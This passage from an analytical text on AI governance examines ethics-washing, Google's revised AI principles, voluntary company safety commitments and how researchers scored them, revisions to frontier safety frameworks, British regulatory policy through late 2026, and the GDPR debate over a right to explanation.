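Critics offer a harsher explanation for the gap between text and practice, which is *ethics-washing*. *How AI tools can—and cannot—help organizations become more ethical* defines this as using the language of principles vaguely and superficially to cover up wrongdoing. Others use the term more loosely for any company that exaggerates its interest in ethics. Hagendorff called ethical principles "essentially weak" because they can't be legally enforced. *Ethics as attention to context* takes up Anaïs Resseguier and Rowena Rodrigues's argument that industry prefers principles because of this weakness. Principles leave a company more freedom than a statute might, so a company that expects regulation has a reason to offer them first.

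The charge concerns both motives and effects, and the evidence for each is different. Motives are hard to establish from outside, and the interviews suggest that many people inside the companies meant what they said. As for effects, Mittelstadt observes that a developer gives up nothing by signing a code without enforceable obligations, can improve its reputation at once, and gives policymakers a reason not to regulate. These effects are possible even if a company's executives are sincere. It is harder to show that principles delayed any law. The EU's expert group issued ethics guidelines with seven requirements in 2019, and the EU proposed binding legislation two years later, so in that case the principles seem to have helped prepare for legislation.

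*Technology as uncharted territory* (2024) reports that many AI ethicists thought a focus on high-level principles had been insufficient at best. Published principles can still be useful, because employees and journalists can hold a company to them, but how useful they are depends on how specific the wording is.

### Google changes its principles

In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google told staff that it would not renew its contract, and in June its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published the company's AI Principles. They set out seven broad aims, including that AI should be socially beneficial and accountable to people, and listed four kinds of application that Google would not pursue. These included weapons and other technologies whose principal purpose was to injure people, and surveillance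 that violated internationally accepted norms.

The four exclusions were much closer to rules than the seven aims, but they still left room for interpretation, and Google itself interpreted them. Software that picks out vehicles in drone footage may help someone aim a missile, but its makers can argue that injury is not its principal purpose. The principles seem to have had some influence on the company's conduct. When Google withdrew from the bidding for a large Pentagon cloud-computing contract in October 2018, it said it could not be sure the work would fit its AI Principles. It also said it lacked some of the government certifications the contract required, so the principles may not have been the deciding reason.

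In February 2025 Google replaced its AI principles. The new version dropped the list of applications Google would not pursue, which had included its promises on weapons and surveillance. It commits the company to appropriate human oversight and to working in line with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, explained the change in a blog post. They pointed to global competition for AI leadership, argued that democracies should lead, and called for companies and governments to work together on AI that, among other things, supports national security.

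There is a reasonable case for letting a company revise its principles. Medicine has revised its codes many times, and a promise that made sense in 2018 might be a mistake if the threats a country faces have changed. But the medical revisions that Mittelstadt describes mostly added protections for patients after a scandal, and a profession made them while courts and legislatures watched. Google, by contrast, removed a restriction on itself in a market where keeping it had become expensive.

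A company can drift away from a principle like "be socially beneficial" for years without changing a word, and outsiders will struggle to prove it. Google's promise not to build weapons was more specific, so the company had to delete it from its published principles to be free to build them without openly breaking its word. Reporters noticed within hours. Publicity was the only consequence that the 2018 text could impose. The deletion doesn't by itself show that Google went on to build anything it would previously have refused. The company needed nobody's consent to make the change, and had no legal duty to consult the employees whose protests had led to the original promise.

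## The voluntary commitments AI companies made to the White House in 2023

Google made its promise on weapons on its own, so it could delete the promise without asking anyone. The commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023 look firmer because a government requested and announced them. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple in July 2024. The companies said they intended to keep to the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force.

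The three-page text contains eight commitments. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the 16 companies on how fully they had kept the commitments. The table gives the number of yes-or-no indicators for each commitment and the companies' average score.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Test models by trying to make them misbehave (*red-teaming*), using both staff and outsiders | 3 | 35% |
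| Share information about risks with governments and other companies | 4 | 53% |
| Protect unreleased *model weights*, the learned numbers that let anyone who has them run the model | 3 | 17% |
| Reward outsiders who report weaknesses | 2 | 34% |
| Mark AI-generated sound and images so that people can identify them | 4 | 92% |
| Publish each model's capabilities, limitations and suitable uses | 7 | 64% |
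| Do research on risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Help to meet society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |

The July text applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company that stayed behind the leaders could have signed it and taken on very few obligations. The September version applied to any model more powerful than the signatory's own best model, so it covered every signatory that kept improving its models.

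The White House set no penalties and created no way to monitor what the companies did. Only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, obliged them to tell the public anything.

### Turning three pages into 30 questions

The commitments don't specify what would count as keeping them. Wang and colleagues therefore picked out 30 phrases from the text and searched each company's own publications for evidence that it had done what each phrase described. They gave a company one point for each phrase with enough evidence and none otherwise.

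The seventh commitment shows how much work this took. In it, companies "commit generally" to empowering their trust and safety teams (the staff who deal with misuse of a product), advancing AI safety research, advancing privacy, protecting children, and managing AI's risks proactively. The researchers drew four indicators from this:

- Does the company empower its trust and safety teams?
- Does it advance AI safety research?
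- Does it take steps to advance privacy?
- Does it take steps to protect children?

These questions are narrower than the original but still vague. For example, a company could protect children by stopping its model from producing abuse images, or by monitoring how young children use its chatbot. So the researchers also wrote criteria for each indicator. To get the point for empowering its trust and safety team, a company had to identify the team and publish evidence that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection got this point. Adobe had described an AI ethics engineering team and some of its work, but the researchers found no clear evidence that it had given its trust and safety staff any power. Adobe also didn't get the point for safety research, because the researchers decided that its work on fairness didn't count.

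Another team could reasonably have scored the companies differently. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 363 (75.6 percent). The whole team settled the rest. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, but two people who each awarded points at random to about half of the cases would agree roughly 50 percent of the time. The researchers blame much of the disagreement on the ambiguous wording. Australia's nursing-home inspectors successfully applied wording as loose as "homelike environment", but they could walk around the building and question the staff.

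The scorers used only documents that the companies had published by 31 December 2024, such as blog posts, technical reports and product policies. They excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis. They argue that this is fairer because each company can control its own score by deciding what to publish.

### Who scored well

OpenAI scored highest with 25 of the 30 points (83 percent), followed by Anthropic with 80 percent, Google with 77 percent and Microsoft with 73 percent. Apple scored lowest with 13 percent. The average was 54 percent according to the paper's abstract and 53.3 percent according to its results section.

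The companies did worst on protecting model weights. The abstract gives an average of 17 percent, with eleven companies at zero, while the results section gives 22.9 percent. The difference comes from Palantir's score. The text counts Palantir among the eleven zeros, but the full score table in the longer version by Wang and colleagues gives it all three points, exactly enough to raise the average from 17 to 22.9 percent. On either figure, most signatories had published nothing about protecting their weights that satisfied the researchers.

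The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, took the top six places and averaged 74 percent, while the other companies averaged 41 percent. Companies that signed in July 2023 also averaged more than those that signed in September (69 percent against 45). These two patterns are hard to separate because all six members were among the seven July signatories. The seventh, Inflection, scored only 37 percent, which suggests that signing early mattered less than being a large developer with close ties to the others. Members also earned points directly from belonging to the forum, since the researchers accepted membership as evidence for two of the information-sharing indicators.

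### What a zero can mean

It is tempting to read an average of 54 percent as showing that the companies broke nearly half of their promises. The study can't support this, and its authors acknowledge the main reason, which is that a company may keep a commitment and publish nothing about it. Suppose that a share *c* of the companies keep a commitment and that a share *d* of those companies publish evidence of it. If the researchers never award a point by mistake, then

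- average score = *c* × *d*

A score of 17 percent could mean that every company protected its model weights but only 17 percent published evidence of it, or that only 17 percent protected their weights and all of those published evidence. A reader can't tell which from the published documents alone.

Companies also have good reasons to stay silent about security, because a detailed account of how they detect disloyal staff would help a disloyal employee. Wang and colleagues accept this, but point out that at least one company earned each of the three points on model weights. Some disclosure therefore seems possible without revealing much that is sensitive.

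The sixth commitment largely avoids the problem because companies had promised to publish. A company that published nothing had broken its word, so *d* is 1 by definition. The average score was 64 percent. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which they had a clear commercial reason to do, but only five reported safety evaluations. The other eleven had not necessarily all broken the commitment, because it covered only new models within its scope and let companies withhold results that would be irresponsible to disclose. These results are still the study's best evidence that companies failed to do something they had promised.

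A company may also have scored zero because a commitment didn't suit it. Some signatories build products mainly on other companies' models and have few weights of their own to protect. The researchers allowed for this when they scored the marking of AI-generated content. Anthropic, which did not make models that produce sound or images, automatically received all four of those points, a sixth of its total. The researchers don't seem to have made the same allowance consistently for model weights, so part of the gap between 92 percent and 17 percent may come from the scoring.

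Points can also mislead, because the researchers credited any constructive step, even when the company did something else that worked against it. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it partnered with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the first signings, describes a similar problem with rewards for outsiders who report weaknesses. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, observed that Google, Microsoft and Meta ran schemes that technically met the commitment but excluded *jailbreaks*, tricks that get a model to ignore its safety training. He thought most companies were technically meeting most commitments, but often weakly.

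OpenAI's perfect score for red-teaming has the same limitation. Transformer cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI rushed its internal tests of its GPT-4o model into a single week. A whistleblower told the newspaper that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. The score and the report could both be right, because the indicators record whether red-teaming took place and which risks it covered, but not whether anyone had time to act on the results. The researchers excluded press reports, the evidence most likely to reveal a lack of time.

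Another option is to ask the companies directly, as Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review did in 2024 with the first seven signatories, six of which replied. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, she found evidence of progress on red-teaming and watermarking, and less on sharing information and public reporting. These replies were also the companies' own accounts, so they can fill gaps in what the companies have published but can't show whether the companies overstate what they have done.

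Even perfect information about compliance wouldn't show that the commitments changed what companies did, because OpenAI and Anthropic might have tested their models just as thoroughly without signing. The researchers suspect that the July signatories scored higher because their existing practices fitted the commitments. Estimating an effect would require scores for the same companies from before July 2023, or for similar companies that never signed, and the study has neither.

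### Three recommendations

Wang and colleagues draw three recommendations from this. Commitments should state precisely both the goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. They should be targeted to suit each company's business. The public should also be able to verify them, for instance through a report six months after signing that lists what the company did about each commitment and whether it would have done so anyway. The researchers praise a web page on which Anthropic matches its actions to its various commitments, but don't treat it as proof that Anthropic met their criteria.

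The second recommendation seems the easiest to adopt, and the White House partly did so in 2024, when it gave companies different duties in a set of commitments on image-based sexual abuse. The first may be harder than it sounds, because nobody has to sign a voluntary text and vague wording may have helped get 16 companies to agree to one. The third would do most to distinguish companies that don't comply from those that don't disclose what they have done. But a report that nobody checks can still be wrong. Salesforce, for example, cited its reward scheme for people who find security flaws as fulfilling the fourth commitment, without specifying that the scheme covered its AI systems.

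### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, the UK government announced that 16 companies, including several from outside the United States, had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each company that hadn't already published a safety framework promised to do so by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Four more companies joined later. The pledge was voluntary, like the White House one, but it was much easier to check because it called for a public document by a set date.

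METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, keeps a list of the frameworks called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. About a month after the deadline, the list included ten of the original 16 signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. The number was still ten in December 2025, according to a later copy of the list. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu had published nothing ten months after the deadline. Of the four companies that joined later, Magic and Nvidia had published frameworks and 01.AI and Minimax had not.

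Ten out of 16 is a respectable result for a promise without penalties, but the pledge didn't cause all ten, because Anthropic had already published its framework in September 2023 and OpenAI had followed within a few months.

Under the Seoul text, companies were also to set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks that existed in December 2025. All described safeguards for released models and some form of accountability. Nine set capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development.

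Most of the thresholds were qualitative, so applying them took considerable judgment. Anthropic's threshold for weapons, for example, was whether a model could "significantly help" people with a basic technical background make and use them. Microsoft defended qualitative thresholds by arguing that the science of assessing these risks was still young. xAI and Magic relied more on numerical test scores, which are easier to check but may measure the wrong thing.

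### How developers have rewritten their own promises

OpenAI rewrote its safety framework in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously promised not to release any model that presented more than a "medium risk". The new version allowed OpenAI to release a model with "High" capabilities once it had sufficiently minimised the risks, while a model with "Critical" capabilities also needed safeguards during development. OpenAI also said it might relax its requirements if a rival had released a similarly dangerous model. The changes divided safety experts, some of whom praised OpenAI for publishing the update at all.

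Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it published the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of causing catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. The third version separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The recommendations for the industry are more demanding, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) states that Anthropic "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The company's plans for improving safety now appear in a published roadmap of goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments".

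Some promises to delay remain, but they depend on competitors. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay development as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors at that level have strong safety measures, it will delay until it matches them. Anthropic makes no firm promise in the policy for what seems the most likely case, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless, though it says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too.

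Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Its thresholds had proved hard to apply, because models passed the quick tests for dangerous biological knowledge while slower laboratory studies remained inconclusive. Governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped. One company might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards that more capable models would need, such as protecting weights against the best-resourced state hackers. If a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace of development. Anthropic could have defined the higher safeguards so loosely that it would easily meet them, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

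The argument about rivals has some merit, since one developer's pause helps little if the others continue. But it weakens the case for voluntary commitments in general. If each developer's restraint depends on the others', none has to act first, and the promises may never take effect. The change also seems hard to reconcile with the Seoul pledge, which made no exception for competitors' actions.

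Anthropic's earlier revisions illustrate the common complaint that rules go out of date. In 2024 it dropped a requirement to test models every three months, because the schedule had forced staff to put the frequency of tests ahead of their quality, and it replaced several numerical test requirements with general ones. It later concluded that fixed lists of safeguards for future models were "overly rigid". These reasons are plausible, but a company that simply found the rules inconvenient would give the same ones, and outsiders have little way to tell the difference.

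Although Anthropic has given up a fairly firm promise about what it would refuse to do, other parts of its policy have become stricter, particularly those on disclosure. It now promises to report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside review if a highly capable model is involved and the public version omits important information. It has also promised to have a third party check about once a year whether it followed its own procedures. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that it had met two of its roadmap goals and had replaced one of them with more detailed goals.

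Other developers appear to have made smaller changes up to late 2025. According to METR's December 2025 comparison, Google DeepMind was on the third version of its framework, which covered harmful manipulation and models that act against their developers' intentions, as well as weapons and cyberattacks. Meta still promised in its framework to stop developing a model if it reached the critical threshold and the company couldn't reduce the risk.

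The best evidence that a voluntary framework can affect conduct comes from OpenAI in August 2026. On 7 August, the company announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company had paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. New monitoring was using about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitored. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) noted that OpenAI's voluntary framework had committed it to pausing at the Critical threshold, and that the company had never before paused development over safety.

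So OpenAI paused training in circumstances that its framework had described in advance. The framework may not have been the only cause. OpenAI was also dealing with a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which would have given any developer a reason to tighten its controls. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the incident, although it had added urgency. On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating, the first the company had given, and described stronger safeguards for release. OpenAI had itself written the threshold, judged that Astra met it and decided when training could resume. It had also announced that it would revise the framework, although by then California had begun to require large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish.

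## Britain's five AI principles without an AI law

In March 2023, four months before the first companies signed the White House commitments, the British government decided to govern AI without a new law or promises from companies. It wrote five principles and expected existing regulators, such as those for data protection, medicines and finance, to apply them with the powers they already had. The principles had no legal force, even over the regulators who were supposed to apply them. They were about as vague as the FSA's principles for banks had been, though the FSA's were binding on the firms it supervised.

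### The 2023 white paper

The UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023) is a *white paper*, a document in which ministers set out a policy, often before they legislate. It sets out five principles:

- AI systems should be safe, secure and robust.
- They should be transparent and explainable to an appropriate degree.
- They should be fair.
- Organisations should oversee them properly, and it should be clear who is accountable.
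- People should be able to challenge a harmful decision and seek redress.

Ministers kept the five principles out of statute because they thought new legal requirements might hold back innovation and make it harder to respond to changes in the technology. They also argued that the risks depended on how people used AI. A chatbot that sorts queries for an online clothes shop, for example, needs much less scrutiny than similar software in medical diagnosis. Ministers thought existing regulators understood these settings, and that a new AI regulator would cause confusion and probably conflict with the existing ones. Without a statute, the government could also avoid a rigid legal definition of AI. It described AI by two characteristics, the ability to learn patterns that its programmers didn't specify and the ability to act without continuous human control.

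Companies had complained that the lack of general AI regulation left them uncertain, and the principles were supposed to make regulators more consistent. But each regulator would interpret the principles for its own sector, so consistency depended on how well the regulators coordinated.

The government expected to add one legal duty later, "when parliamentary time allows". It would require regulators to have *due regard* to the principles, which means considering them properly when making decisions. Ministers reserved the right to drop this duty if the voluntary version worked.

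The UK government also stated that its approach would create no new rights or routes to redress at first. One of its examples was an automated triage system that gives wrong medical advice, where it may be unclear who is liable and the patient may struggle to get compensation. The accountability principle called for "clear lines of accountability", but nobody had a new duty to decide how responsibility was divided between the hospital and the system's provider. The government defined accountability as an expectation that organisations take appropriate measures to make their systems work properly, which leaves out a second party who can judge those measures and impose consequences.

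### Many regulators, none in charge

Critics of the approach have mainly objected to regulators' weak powers and uneven expertise, and to gaps between their responsibilities. For example, the medicines regulator may treat the triage software as a medical device, while the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) oversees the use of patients' data, the Care Quality Commission inspects the hospital, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission deals with discrimination. If older patients wait too long because the provider trained the software on unsuitable data, each body could reasonably think another was better placed to act.

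At least 13 British regulators have remits relating to AI, according to Computer Weekly, but none is dedicated to it. After an inquiry lasting over a year, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) described the law as "patchy and confused" and found that no single body coordinated regulation. The committee was also concerned that large developers could pass liability on to deployers, who often have fewer resources and are less able to spot a fault. A regulator that oversees only the deployer, such as a hospital, can't do much about this.

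The evidence is mixed on whether regulators have enough powers. In 2024 the main regulators told a House of Commons committee that they were well placed to deal with AI in their sectors, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. The committee still wanted the government to finish an analysis of gaps in their powers, and to report to Parliament every quarter on whether it was time to legislate. Two years later, several regulators told the human rights inquiry that their greatest hurdle was a lack of resources, as Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK* reported. That would be consistent with existing law covering most everyday uses of AI but few people being available to enforce it, though public bodies also have an interest in asking for money. In February 2024 the government had announced £10 million to build up regulators' AI expertise.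 Split equally between 13 regulators, that would be about £770,000 each, which wouldn't pay for many specialists.

The objection about powers is stronger for the most capable models. The government's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, tests these models and is well regarded, but developers give it access voluntarily. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identified ten gaps in Britain's AI safety arrangements. No official has a statutory power to obtain a model before release, developers have no general duty to report serious incidents, and the government has no power to halt a dangerous release.

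### From "appropriate transparency" to a letter to a job applicant

In the white paper, transparency means giving relevant people appropriate information about a system, such as when and why an organisation uses it. Explainability is the extent to which those people can access, interpret and understand how the system makes decisions. Both should be proportionate to the risk. The government accepted that an AI system's logic cannot always be explained in a way people can understand, and added that some human decisions are no easier to explain.

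A company can find much more detail on what this requires in *Explaining Decisions Made with AI*. The ICO and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, published it in May 2020, almost three years before the white paper set out the principle. The ICO wrote it to help organisations comply with data-protection law, which Britain had kept in largely European form after leaving the EU.

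The guidance distinguishes six kinds of explanation. Suppose an employer uses software to score job applications and rejects an applicant with a low score:

| Kind of explanation | What the applicant might learn |
|---|---|
| Rationale | The score was low mainly because the application showed no experience of managing staff |
| Responsibility | Who answers for the software, and whom to ask for a review by a person |
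| Data | Which parts of the application the software used, and what data its developer trained it on |
| Fairness | How the employer checks for bias, and whether similar applicants got similar scores |
| Safety and performance | How accurate the scores are, and how the employer monitors them |
| Impact | What effects on applicants the employer considered before using the software |

The employer first decides which of these matter most, based on the sector, the effect on the person, the kind of data, the urgency of the decision and the audience. For a rejected applicant it would probably put rationale and fairness first. It then documents where the data came from and checks that it can extract the necessary information from the system. If the model is too complex to interpret directly, the ICO expects the employer to have weighed the risks of using it and to add tools such as feature attribution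 or counterfactual explanations. Somebody must turn the results into plain reasons, and the recruiters need training so that they don't treat a score as a fact. Finally, the employer decides how to present the explanation, perhaps as a short letter with more detail on request.

To prepare the guidance, the ICO had asked two citizens' juries about the trade-off between accuracy and explanation. The jurors cared more about accuracy when AI helped diagnose a stroke, and more about explanations when it screened job applicants or dealt with offenders. This supports the white paper's argument that transparency should depend on the setting.

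The guidance is more specific than the principle, but it mostly sets out a procedure and leaves the employer to decide what is good enough. The guidance itself isn't binding, but the data-protection law behind it is, and the ICO can fine a company that breaks that law up to £17.5 million or 4 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. That law applies only to personal data, so the same principle may have much less force when another regulator applies it to a different kind of system.

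### Enforcement, and the 2025 change to automated decisions

In practice regulators enforce the older laws, and the ICO's cases show that this can change what companies do. In October 2023 it issued a preliminary enforcement notice to Snap, the company behind Snapchat, because Snap seemed not to have properly assessed the privacy risks its "My AI" chatbot posed to users, particularly children. Snap carried out a more thorough assessment, and the ICO closed the case in 2024 without a penalty. The ICO also audited companies that supply AI recruitment tools and found that some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics, while others guessed candidates' gender or ethnicity from their names. It made almost 300 recommendations in November 2024, and the companies fully or partly accepted all of them.

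Accepting a recommendation is weaker evidence than carrying it out, and the audited companies had agreed to take part, so others may be worse. Still, both cases show that an outside body examined particular systems and got companies to respond, which studies of ethics codes could rarely show. The ICO relied on data-protection law in both cases and could have done the same without the white paper.

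Parliament has since relaxed part of that law. It used to bar organisations from making decisions with legal or similarly significant effects by software alone, unless the decision was necessary for a contract, another law authorised it, or the person had explicitly consented. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 removed most of this bar. Since the change took effect in February 2026, an employer can generally rely on other legal grounds to let software alone reject job applicants, provided it gives them information about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Much tighter limits still apply when the decision relies on sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

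The Act counts a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The standard is open-ended, although ministers can add detail through regulations. A nurse who examines the patient before accepting the triage software's ranking is clearly involved. One who approves 200 rankings an hour may not be, but a hospital could argue that she is and withhold the safeguards. The Act also gave the ICO stronger investigative powers, including the power to make people attend interviews and require a company to commission a technical report. So Britain now restricts solely automated decisions less in advance and relies more on safeguards and investigation afterwards. But the Joint Committee on Human Rights found that people often don't know software was involved in a decision, which makes them unlikely to use the safeguards.

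### A register of the government's own algorithms

The government set more specific requirements for its own use of algorithms. In 2020 an algorithm that estimated school grades after exams were cancelled caused a public outcry. The following year the government introduced the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template that public bodies fill in and publish for each *algorithmic tool* they use. The UK government's *Guidance for organisations using the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* defines the term broadly to include AI and other complex algorithms that a public body has built or bought. The standard covers a tool if it significantly influences decisions that affect the public or interacts with the public directly.

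Each record has two parts, according to Universidad de los Andes' *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*. Tier 1 is a plain-language summary for the public. Tier 2 gives experts more detail, including who is responsible for the tool, which supplier built it, what data and model it uses, how staff review its results, how a person can appeal, and what risks the department has identified. Departments can withhold sensitive information. A hospital that completed the template would have to answer most of the questions that the word "transparent" leaves open.

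Accounts differ on when the standard became compulsory. Ministers announced in February 2024 that departments would have to use it. According to Digital Government Hub's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub* (2025), the government last updated its policy on scope and exemptions in December 2024. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on an OECD website, dates the requirement for departments and their associated public bodies to 2025. The requirement rests on government policy rather than statute, so a department that ignores it faces no fine.

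| Date | Records published | Where the count comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 6 | OECD OPSI, a public-sector innovation observatory |
| November 2024 | 9 | The Guardian |
| January 2025 | 33 | House of Commons Public Accounts Committee |
| April 2026 | 125 | *Designing transparency for government AI* |

Departments and other public bodies published 33 records in the first 38 months, fewer than one a month. Over the next 15 months they added 92, or about six a month. The February 2024 announcement alone doesn't seem to have been enough, because the Guardian found nine months later that no Whitehall department had registered a tool since. The number rose after the press criticised the delay and the government settled which tools were in scope. In March 2025 the Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, warned that slow progress on transparency put public trust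 at risk. The government also gave departments until the end of 2025 to publish a record for every in-scope tool they had identified by March that year, and *Designing transparency for government AI* reports that they met the deadline.

These pressures came so close together that their effects are hard to separate, and departments were probably also using more AI. But the sequence suggests that calling a duty mandatory achieved little until somebody specified its scope, set a date and counted the results.

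The target left out the departments' associated public bodies, although the duty covers them too. Departments also identified their own tools, so an outsider can count 125 records but can't tell what share of the government's tools they represent or whether they are accurate. The standard has clearly changed what departments disclose, but there is much less evidence that it has changed which tools they use or how they use them.

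### British policy in late 2026

By early December 2026 the government had still not introduced a general AI bill. In the July 2024 King's Speech, which set out the session's planned legislation, it had promised to seek requirements for developers of the most powerful models. The Joint Committee on Human Rights called in September 2026 for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator. Rijo (2026) reports in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* that the committee wants high-risk systems to need approval before use. The committee would put broad principles in statute and leave the detail to codes of practice, which officials can update more quickly. This would give the principles legal force and keep some of the white paper's flexibility.

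The government's reply was due in mid-November. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that ministers published it on 20 November and emphasised the role of existing regulators. But the Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), dated 1 December, complains that no reply had appeared. The signatories may have written the letter before the reply was published.

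On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that countries should agree on common principles before passing further national legislation. He hopes to get the G20 to agree on AI safety at a summit in November 2027, although he acknowledged that governments might have to act sooner. He also proposed four new principles, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). Humans should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and intervene, developers should disclose risks and report incidents rapidly, independent experts should verify how developers manage risks, and AI should serve good ends. The second and third are more specific than anything on transparency in the 2023 list, but they are no more binding.

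Ministers are pursuing narrower legislation in the meantime. In October they proposed a clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). Burnham accepted that the bill wouldn't fully address the wider problems. The government has also rejected a proposal to ban superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) from Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who chairs the human rights committee. More than 70 MPs and peers had supported it, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026).

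### Flexibility or delay?

Supporters of the British approach can argue that it let the government respond to problems as they appeared. It set up the AI Security Institute within months of the white paper. It later banned the use of AI to make intimate images of people without their consent, and it can now ask Parliament for powers suited to current models. A statute from 2023 might have concentrated on the wrong risks. Ministers now worry about AI systems that help to build their successors, a risk the white paper hardly mentioned. Most leading developers are American or Chinese, so there is also a reasonable case for seeking international agreement first.

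The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has made another argument for looking beyond legislation. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) recalled that Parliament's early laws to protect children in factories achieved little because the state couldn't enforce them, until it created a factory inspectorate in 1833. The nursing-home evidence also suggests that good inspectors can matter more than detailed rules. But the factory inspectors had a legal right to enter the mills, while the AI Security Institute has expertise but still needs developers' permission. The comparison therefore supports giving the institute powers as well as staff.

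Uncertainty about the technology is a good reason not to prescribe particular safety methods, but a much weaker reason for a government to go without powers to see models, receive incident reports and stop a release. It would want those powers whichever risk turned out to matter most. Schuett and colleagues also advised starting with principles, but binding ones with close oversight. Britain adopted flexible principles but few of these other measures.

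The reasons for waiting have also changed. In 2023 ministers said that early legislation might burden innovators, and in 2026 the government wanted an international agreement first. In *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, Breese (2026) reported in October that the government was struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should cover. The delay to the due-regard duty is the hardest to defend as flexibility, because the duty would have applied only to regulators, not companies, and would have left regulators free to use their judgment. Parliament has still not enacted it more than three and a half years after the white paper.

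## The European right to an explanation of an automated decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, bars decisions made by software alone. Britain removed most of this bar from its own law in 2025, but the EU has kept it. The GDPR also contains a transparency principle at least as broad as the British one. Article 5 requires organisations to process personal data "lawfully, fairly and in a transparent manner". But the European principle is binding law, more specific articles support it, and a person who thinks an organisation has broken it can complain to a regulator and then go to court. Two women did so after companies turned them down, and their cases supplied much of the detail missing from the GDPR.

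### What the GDPR requires

Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The three exceptions are contract, legal authorisation and explicit consent, the same as under the old British bar. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person have a human step in, give their view and contest the decision.

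Under Article 15(1)(h), anyone can ask an organisation whether it makes automated decisions of this kind about them. If it does, it must give them "meaningful information about the logic involved" and tell them what the processing means for them and what consequences it may have. Articles 13 and 14 require organisations to provide the same information without being asked, around the time they obtain the data. Under Article 12, all of it has to be concise, intelligible and in plain language.

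These articles are more specific than the principle in Article 5, but "meaningful" is still open-ended. A lender reading them in 2018 couldn't tell whether to send a refused applicant a general leaflet, a list of reasons or the formula behind her score.

### Was there a right to an explanation?

The GDPR mentions an explanation only once, in recital 71, a paragraph of the preamble. The recital lists safeguards that people should have against automated decisions, including the right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". Article 22 lists nearly the same safeguards but omits the right to an explanation.

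In 2016 the researchers Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote that the GDPR would create a "right to explanation", and the press took up the phrase. In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) replied that it would not. They distinguished an explanation of how a system works from an explanation of one decision. A credit agency can tell applicants before it scores them that it considers income and debts, but it can explain why one of them got a low score only after it has scored her.

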